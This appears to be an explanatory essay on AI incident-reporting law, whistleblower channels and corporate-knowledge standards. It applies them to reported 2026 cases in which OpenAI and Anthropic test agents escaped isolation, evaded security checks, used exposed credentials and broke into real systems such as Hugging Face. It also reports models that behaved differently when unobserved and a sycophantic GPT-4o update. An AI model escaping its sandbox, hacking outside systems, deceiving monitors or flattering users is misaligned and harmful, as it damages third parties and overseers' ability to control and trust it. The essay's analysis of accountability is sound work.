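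OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. That finding is consistent with Toner's account, because directors can lose trust in an executive over what he tells them without thinking a particular product is dangerous.

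OpenAI's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT may have been innocent. The company released it as a "research preview", built on a kind of model that customers could already use, and few people there expected it to be important. A company with no rule about which launches go to the board can easily fail to mention one. What Altman told the board about the three additions is more serious, because a director who asks whether a safety panel approved something is entitled to a correct answer. Altman was concealing the truth if he knew his answer was wrong, but if he was repeating what someone had told him, the board had the same problem as NASA's senior reviewers.

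The Delaware lawsuits offered little help in OpenAI's case, because its board governed a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In September 2024 OpenAI said a board committee would receive briefings on safety evaluations of major models and could delay a release.

### California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that any frontier developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

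- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorization, and death or injury results
- a model contributes to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for instance through a cyberattack
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe

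The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Deception is the only kind of incident that must be reported before somebody is hurt or a catastrophe has happened. Under a similar rule, NASA would have had to report the loss of Challenger but none of the earlier flights that returned with damaged seals. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge user either, even if the law had existed in June 2025, because a person describing gun violence to a chatbot isn't a critical safety incident.

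A large developer must let certain staff report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It must give the person monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report.

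This rule directly addresses stranded warnings. It would have required someone to answer Rodney Rocha's first email about Columbia's wing, which never got a reply. It would also have put the engineers' concerns in front of people above Ham, although a quarterly briefing is far too slow for a sixteen-day flight. A quarterly briefing could also have come too late at OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face about seven weeks after staff first saw them using a message board.

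The channel is open only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A tester who thinks a chatbot has become too flattering probably doesn't qualify. Neither do contractors, such as Irregular's staff. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in its passage, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

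SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing these employees for taking such concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with power to investigate. An outside safety group isn't on that list, so this provision may not help the three researchers whom OpenAI fired for allegedly sharing information with such a group.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and four kinds of incident as California's law but imposes different duties.

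| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that one happened, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did |
| Anonymous channel for staff | Required at large developers | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
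| Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state agrees to |

Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and its requirement of a definite incident, but legislators won a shorter deadline and a broader trigger, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The trigger may matter more than the deadline, because it prevents a developer from postponing its report until an internal investigation is finished. The clock starts once the developer has learned enough to make it reasonable to conclude that an incident occurred. But the Act doesn't say whose knowledge counts as the developer's, or whether facts held by two different teams can be combined. Courts have disagreed about combining knowledge in this way since the Bank of New England case.

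The final version of New York's AI safety law dropped the outside audit requirements and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). The law therefore gives employees in New York no new way to raise concerns inside their companies, although members of the public will be able to report incidents to the state.

New York is still setting up the office that will receive the reports. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration for large developers opened on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

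Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Outsiders will see only anonymized annual totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York (for New York, see Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, but it could also turn the state offices into silos. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states share reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The federal government may replace both laws. The Trump administration wants a single national standard, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

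### Europe's duty to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment, with no minimum number of victims.

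A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies the deadlines. Companies that sign it promise a first report within:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. The code also asks companies to make someone at board level responsible for overseeing the most serious risks.

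### Models that never leave the company

Many of the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during internal testing, so these laws would apply to those failures only if the laws cover models that the public can't use.

At least on paper, the American laws cover models whether or not the developer releases them. They define a frontier model by how much computing went into training it, and the incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. New York's law is narrower in one way, because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

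But the Hugging Face break-in might not have counted as an incident. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, The Next Web reported. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. That leaves deception as a possible ground for a report. A regulator could point out that the agents evaded automated security checks at OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that this didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, or that a hacking test was bound to provoke it. A company's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that it didn't have to report the break-in to either state.

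In Europe, the incident looks serious enough to report, but the law may not cover the model. Article 55 duties apply once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI says an internal research model it never released did most of the work. Some lawyers also cite an exemption for research and testing before release.

There are two arguments on the other side. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it, which would make little sense if nothing before release mattered. And guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025 treat everything a company builds from one large initial training run as the same model, before and after release. On that reading, internal versions of a product are covered, which seems to include the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 behind Anthropic's January break-in. The second argument is weaker for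 a research model that shares no such run with anything on sale, and OpenAI's may be one. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and no court has ruled on the question.

Even if all these laws had applied, they would have changed little about the timing of disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly a day after identifying the victim, sooner than any of the deadlines required. The warnings that could have prevented the break-in came in May and June, when there was no incident to report. At Anthropic, by its own account, no employee had read the transcripts, so even New York's reporting period would not have started until July.

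### The current investigations

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

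The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. Alabama has also subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have demanded that it preserve its documents.

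Congress has had less success. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident to the company's leaders and when the company must tell the government. In his September letter, he listed this among the questions Anthropic had failed to answer fully. He said the company had not responded at all to his question about how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorized environment. A company can't simply leave a question unanswered when it responds to a subpoena.

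### Do reporting channels work?

Aviation has the longest experience with confidential reporting. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

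The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. So in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send them to NASA, which removes names before sharing anything. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA has received more than two million reports and sends out alerts about urgent hazards.

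The number of reports shows that people will report if they trust whoever receives the report, and each report describes something that a rule limited to disasters would miss. It is harder to show that the system saves lives. US airline travel has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. NASA also cautions that the reports can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them.

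The 737 MAX exposed another limit of NASA's reporting system: a pilot's warning reached a government database, but the aircraft kept flying. In November 2018, between the two crashes, an airline captain used the system to report that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The Dallas Morning News found the report in March 2019, after the second crash.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) examines records from internal hotlines at more than a thousand US companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines in later years. The hotlines may have caught problems early, or well-run companies may both attract more reports and get into less trouble. A study of this kind can't fully separate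 these explanations.

The usual objection to these rules is that they produce paperwork, and Delaware's rule encourages it. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) told directors that the Boeing decision showed the importance of overseeing safety, and that for litigation it was "perhaps even more important" to document that oversight in a form they could show to shareholders. A board could follow that advice with a quarterly slide listing no safety problems. Blue Bell's directors heard about the good audit, and a committee might have heard about the same audit every quarter.

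California's rule is harder to satisfy that way, because officers and directors must see the employees' reports as well as the company's responses. The person who made the report also gets a monthly update and will notice if nothing has happened. The state will publish only combined figures, so outsiders won't learn how many reports each company receives or how long it takes to act on them. A company could test its own channel by sending a realistic mock report through it and measuring how long the report takes to reach a director.

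## What an AI developer should be held to know

Anthropic says nobody there knew before July 2026 that its models had broken into real systems, although its servers had held evidence of one break-in since January. Whether the company knew earlier depends on what counts as a company's knowledge. It could be what senior decision-makers knew, what any responsible employee knew, or what all the employees knew between them. It could also be what a reasonable system for gathering and passing on information would have revealed, or everything in the company's records. Courts have used versions of most of these standards, and philosophers have asked which of them describe knowledge at all.

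### What senior people knew

The best argument for looking only at senior people is that a company acts through their decisions, and they can act only on what they believe. In *When do groups know* (The Philosophers' Magazine), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues for the related view that a group's justified beliefs must rest on those of its members, perhaps a significant share of the members with authority over the subject.

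Lackey gives an example involving three Chicago police officers, which Hiller and Randall (2022) discuss at length in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*. One officer knows that a boy is missing. Another, the boy's neighbor, knows that he left home in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt. The third has seen a boy in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking through a park with a man. Nobody has combined these facts, so Lackey denies that the department knows where the boy probably is. Perhaps it should have known, but she thinks that is a different criticism from saying that it did know.

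The main failing of this standard is that a company can keep its senior people ignorant. Lackey argues that if everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows that smoking is dangerous, the company can't get rid of that evidence by officially declining to accept it. But Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, points out that the company could instead enlarge its board with people who had never heard of the danger. The new board might sincerely believe that smoking was harmless, yet the company would be no less responsible. If so, a company can be fully responsible for a danger it doesn't know about, and its critics don't have to prove that it secretly knew.

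Lackey's theory also limits what a company can say in its defense. According to Brown's *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, Lackey tests a group's belief against the evidence its members should have had as well as the evidence they did have. OpenAI's incident leaders may not have known about the agents' message board when they restarted the tests on 7 July. On this view, they still weren't justified in believing that the tests were safe, because the staff who had handled the June alert could have told them about the board.

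### What employees knew, separately or together

Most American courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing whatever any responsible employee knew. This rule is simple, and it prevents executives from protecting the company by staying uninformed. But Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, objects that it works only when one person knows everything that matters. A company can avoid the rule by dividing the work among enough people, and large companies often do so without trying.

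Adding up what all the employees knew closes that gap, and the First Circuit accepted this approach in the Bank of New England case. Its main failing is that a company can have all the facts without having drawn the conclusion. Diamantis, a law professor, gives the example of someone handed $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, who doesn't know whether they have five dollars until they add up the amounts.

Employees' opinions are even harder to combine than facts. Lackey imagines 99 prison guards who all know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third have good reason to suspect Alan, a third Bart and a third Chris. All 99 believe that one of the three is planning to escape, but for each suspect, 66 guards believe he isn't. If the group's beliefs were decided by majority vote, the guards would believe both that one of the three is planning an escape and that none of them is.

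Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. A rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can't always turn consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent set of group judgments. In their later work on group agents, they argue that a group needs some way of reasoning as a group, such as voting on the premises and accepting whatever follows, even though its conclusions may then differ from those of most members. So a court can safely combine what different OpenAI teams saw, but it can't combine one team's alarm with another's judgment that a test may continue and treat the result as OpenAI's opinion.

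### What a reasonable inquiry would have revealed

In *Should have known*, Sanford Goldberg argues that someone should have known a fact if others legitimately expected them to know or take care to find out certain things, they needed to know the fact to meet that expectation, and they did not know it. Such expectations often come from a role, as when a patient expects a doctor to know about a drug's dangers. In a note, Goldberg asks whether a sanitation department should have known about full bins that none of its workers saw, but leaves the question open.

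This approach is strong because it doesn't require pretending that someone knew. A developer that turns off its models' usual safeguards because the tests are isolated has taken on a role in which others can expect it to know whether the isolation works.

The main weakness of a reasonableness standard is that "reasonable" is vague, and after an accident almost any check looks reasonable. Diamantis proposes a more precise test, which he calls a functional account. Under it, a company knows whatever its employees know at work, plus any conclusion that follows from that knowledge and isn't too distant. Distance depends on effort, meaning the cost of a system that would let some employee draw the conclusion, and on obviousness, meaning the proportion of similar companies with systems that would do so. To keep this a test of knowledge, Diamantis requires more than reasonableness. The conclusion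 must take relatively little effort, and a large majority of similar companies must have been able to draw it.

Comparing an AI developer with its peers works badly because it has so few. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had left some of their hacking tests without the monitoring they used elsewhere. If industry practice sets the standard, each company's lapse helps to excuse the other's. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios to receive weather warnings. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so common practice is no defense. They think a developer that ignores its own logs has a weaker excuse than the tugboat owner, whose boats hadn't received the warnings.

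### Everything in the records

Some scholars come close to arguing that a company knows every word it has stored, though hardly anyone goes that far. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes legal scholars who start from the theory that a notebook or phone can be part of a person's mind. They conclude that a company's knowledge includes what its databases and algorithms contain. Mukherjee and Chang would also stop a developer from claiming ignorance of risks reflected in its training data. That data can include much of the public internet, so a developer would have trouble claiming ignorance of almost any published danger.

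Nagel gives the best example in favor of the view that a company can know things its employees don't. She used Google to find a restaurant and navigate there, stayed about 90 minutes, then navigated back to her hotel. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner, although presumably none of its employees do. It would be odd for the company to claim not to know this when its software uses the information to decide what to show her next.

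Most stored records aren't used in this way. Hiller and Randall argue that what a group knows depends on how it is set up to use its information. Scientists may collectively know a result that no living person remembers, because they maintain journals and indexes for finding such results again. A police department doesn't know about a clue buried in an archive that its officers rarely search. Anthropic's unread transcripts were more like the police archive. The main failing of the records standard is that it treats storing information as knowing it, which also gives companies a reason to delete records.

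### Three situations

To apply the standards, we have to say exactly which fact the company is supposed to have known.

| Standard | OpenAI, end of May 2026: agents had reached the internet when barred from it | Anthropic, before 23 July 2026: its models had broken into real systems | OpenAI, before 24 April 2025: the GPT-4o update was sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior decision-makers | Not shown | No, by its account | Not shown |
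| Any responsible employee | Yes | No, by its account | No; some testers only felt that something was off |
| Sum of employees' knowledge | Yes | No, by its account | Perhaps, if the company gets credit for the inference |
| Reasonable inquiry | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Everything in the records | Yes | Yes | Only if stored test conversations showed it |

In OpenAI's May case, a team inside the company had seen the problem, so the main disagreement is over how senior someone must be for their knowledge to count as the company's. OpenAI reports that on 26 May other agents found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent then set up a web proxy there. OpenAI has found no link between these events and the July attack, and it doesn't say in its report that anyone noticed them at the time. The team had seen enough to give OpenAI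 a reason to repair the isolation, but the company's records of 26 May also gave it a reason to worry about Hugging Face in particular. Only the records standard would automatically count those events as something OpenAI knew.

Anthropic would not be held to have known under any of the standards based on what people knew, but it would be under the other two, because a careful check before the tests could have revealed the open connection, and once Anthropic searched the transcripts, it found three incidents within a day. Under Diamantis's account, the company would probably not be held to have known, because that account starts from what employees know and nobody had read the transcripts.

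The records standard does worst in the sycophancy case, because OpenAI's files can't have contained the result of a test that nobody ran. Adding up the employees' knowledge does a little better. Some people knew that the update rewarded the model for pleasing users, others were studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and the testers had vague doubts. Together these support a suspicion but not a finding. Under a standard of reasonable inquiry, OpenAI would probably be held to have known, because it had told the public that its models shouldn't flatter people, so users could expect it to check. This is only probable because an early test for sycophancy might have missed what experienced testers could barely describe.

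Reasonable inquiry is the best of the five for deciding whether a developer should have run a check, warned someone or paid for the harm. It doesn't show that anyone knew the truth, so it can't support an accusation of lying.

### When an agent writes down the hazard

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the company it was attacking was real. If an employee had written that in a work log, a court could attribute the knowledge to Anthropic. An AI model isn't an employee or a legal person, but Nagel suggests we might have to count some algorithms among a group's members.

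Hiller and Randall offer a less drastic answer by changing the story of the missing boy. In their version, the three officers file their reports in a central system. When the system has enough information about a missing child, it turns on a light and prints a page, which a clerk takes to the mayor without reading it. Hiller and Randall say the department then knows where the boy probably is, although no officer does. If the system breaks down, the department doesn't know, even though the officers know just as much as before.

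Lackey resists this kind of conclusion. In another of her examples, a computer at a UN commission calculates that a birth rate is rising and automatically sends the result to a newspaper. She compares this to an automatic door opening. The commission's members, unaware of the result, would still vote as if the birth rate weren't rising. Hiller and Randall reply that the commission could agree in advance to let the computer's result determine its vote. Anthropic's new blocking monitors work much like that, because they stop a dangerous action before anyone has heard about it.

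An agent's note should count as the developer's knowledge once it reaches a system that the developer relies on to raise an alarm or stop the work, even if staff ignore the alarm. A note that goes straight into storage is only evidence of what the developer could have found out. Mukherjee and Chang treat a system's warnings mainly as evidence of what its developer should have foreseen.

Not every such note should count as the developer's knowledge, because agents' reasoning is unreliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, while insisting that it was in a simulation, sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether or not it was. When asked later, it was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Another model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. If everything these models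 wrote counted as Anthropic's knowledge, the company would be held to have known contradictory things about whether the targets were real.

Developers can deal with this by treating an agent's warning, such as "this may be a real company", as a good reason to check. Checking takes little effort, so it is worthwhile even if such warnings are often wrong. An agent's claim that everything is simulated is a poor reason to skip the check.

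### How much searching is enough?

A reasonable developer doesn't have to read every record, but AI has made records so easy to search that having too many is a weak excuse for missing a warning. Diamantis likewise treats companies in general as knowing more as information becomes easier to process.

Perrier turns this idea into a score for how well a company could establish a particular fact:

score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T* / *T*₀)

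Here *T* is the time a search takes, *T*₀ is a reference time chosen for the situation, and *e* is the chance that the search gives a wrong answer. The company should have known the fact if its best available search scores above some threshold. If the reference time is 30 days, an AI search that takes ten days and is wrong a quarter of the time scores 0.56. A hundred people reading Anthropic's 481 million transcripts at one a minute would need about 40 years, so their search would score about 0.002 even if they never made a mistake. Perrier would also treat a deliberate decision to skip a cheap, reliable search as possible evidence of willful blindness, which courts can punish as if the company had known.

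The formula gives a precise answer only after someone has chosen the reference time and the threshold. Someone must also think to ask the question, which Anthropic's staff did only after OpenAI's disclosure.

A fair rule would require a developer to look for failures of the safeguards it relies on. When a hacking test relies on isolation, checking whether anything reached the internet is an obvious step and requires no knowledge of how the models might misbehave. It would be unreasonable to expect a developer to search for every danger that a critic might think of afterward.

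Reliability matters as well as cost. Anthropic's large search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but not strong evidence that it missed nothing. A search that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five. A developer could learn more by planting realistic fake incidents in its records and counting how many the search misses. If the fakes resemble real incidents, a statistical bound that Perrier recommends implies that 150 of them would be enough for 95% confidence that the true miss rate was at most ten percentage points above the measured one.

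These expectations should be higher for an AI developer than for, say, a hospital that uses the same models, because the developer makes the search tool and understands its weaknesses better than any customer.

### Does this punish companies for looking?

Diamantis describes a problem with holding a company responsible for what it finds. An internal audit can prevent wrongdoing, but it can also give the company the knowledge that makes its conduct a crime. A company that expects its logs to be used against it may keep fewer of them. This risk is greatest under the records standard, but any rule that counts only what people actually knew creates some of the same temptation.

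A reasonable-inquiry standard mostly removes the reward for ignorance, because a company that doesn't look is still responsible for what it would have found. How well this works depends on the penalties and on what a court can prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard goes on to hurt people. A company that knew about it and did nothing pays $100 million, while one that didn't know but should have pays $60 million. If the second company never looked and kept no logs, a court can establish what it should have known only half the time, so it expects to pay $30 million.

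A company that investigates and fixes the hazard pays only for the repair. Ignorance is still cheaper if the repair costs more than $30 million, but under a rule that counted only actual knowledge, it would always be cheaper. Courts could reduce the financial advantage of ignorance by holding missing logs against the company and by treating a deliberate failure to look as seriously as knowledge. They could also give a company that finds its own problem a reasonable time to fix it before the discovery counts against it.

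The objection is strongest for agents' written reasoning, because a developer can change what its agents write. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that in experiments, penalizing models for their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer heavily liable for every worrying sentence could train its models to stop writing such sentences without making the models safer. This is another reason to hold developers responsible for how they monitor their agents rather than for each thing the agents write.

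### Blame and the duty to learn

A company can fail to know something it should have known without being to blame. Goldberg allows that someone may have failed to meet a legitimate expectation without being at fault. Blame also depends on what the people involved had reason to suspect. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly distinguish blame and legal liability from responsibility for preventing the next incident. They divide that responsibility among developers, their testing partners, system operators and others.

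The distinction helps in judging Anthropic's failure to search its transcripts for break-ins. Before July 2026, its staff believed that the tests were sealed off, so this was a modest lapse. Their failure to check the connection beforehand was worse. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, every developer running similar tests had reason to know that isolation could fail. A developer that still hadn't searched its own records weeks later would have had little excuse, even if its tests and records hadn't changed. Anthropic started searching within two days of the disclosure.

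A developer's duty to learn from a failure also applies when people haven't agreed on who was at fault. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or Irregular was more at fault for the open connection, but the two companies can still decide who will check the connection before the next test.
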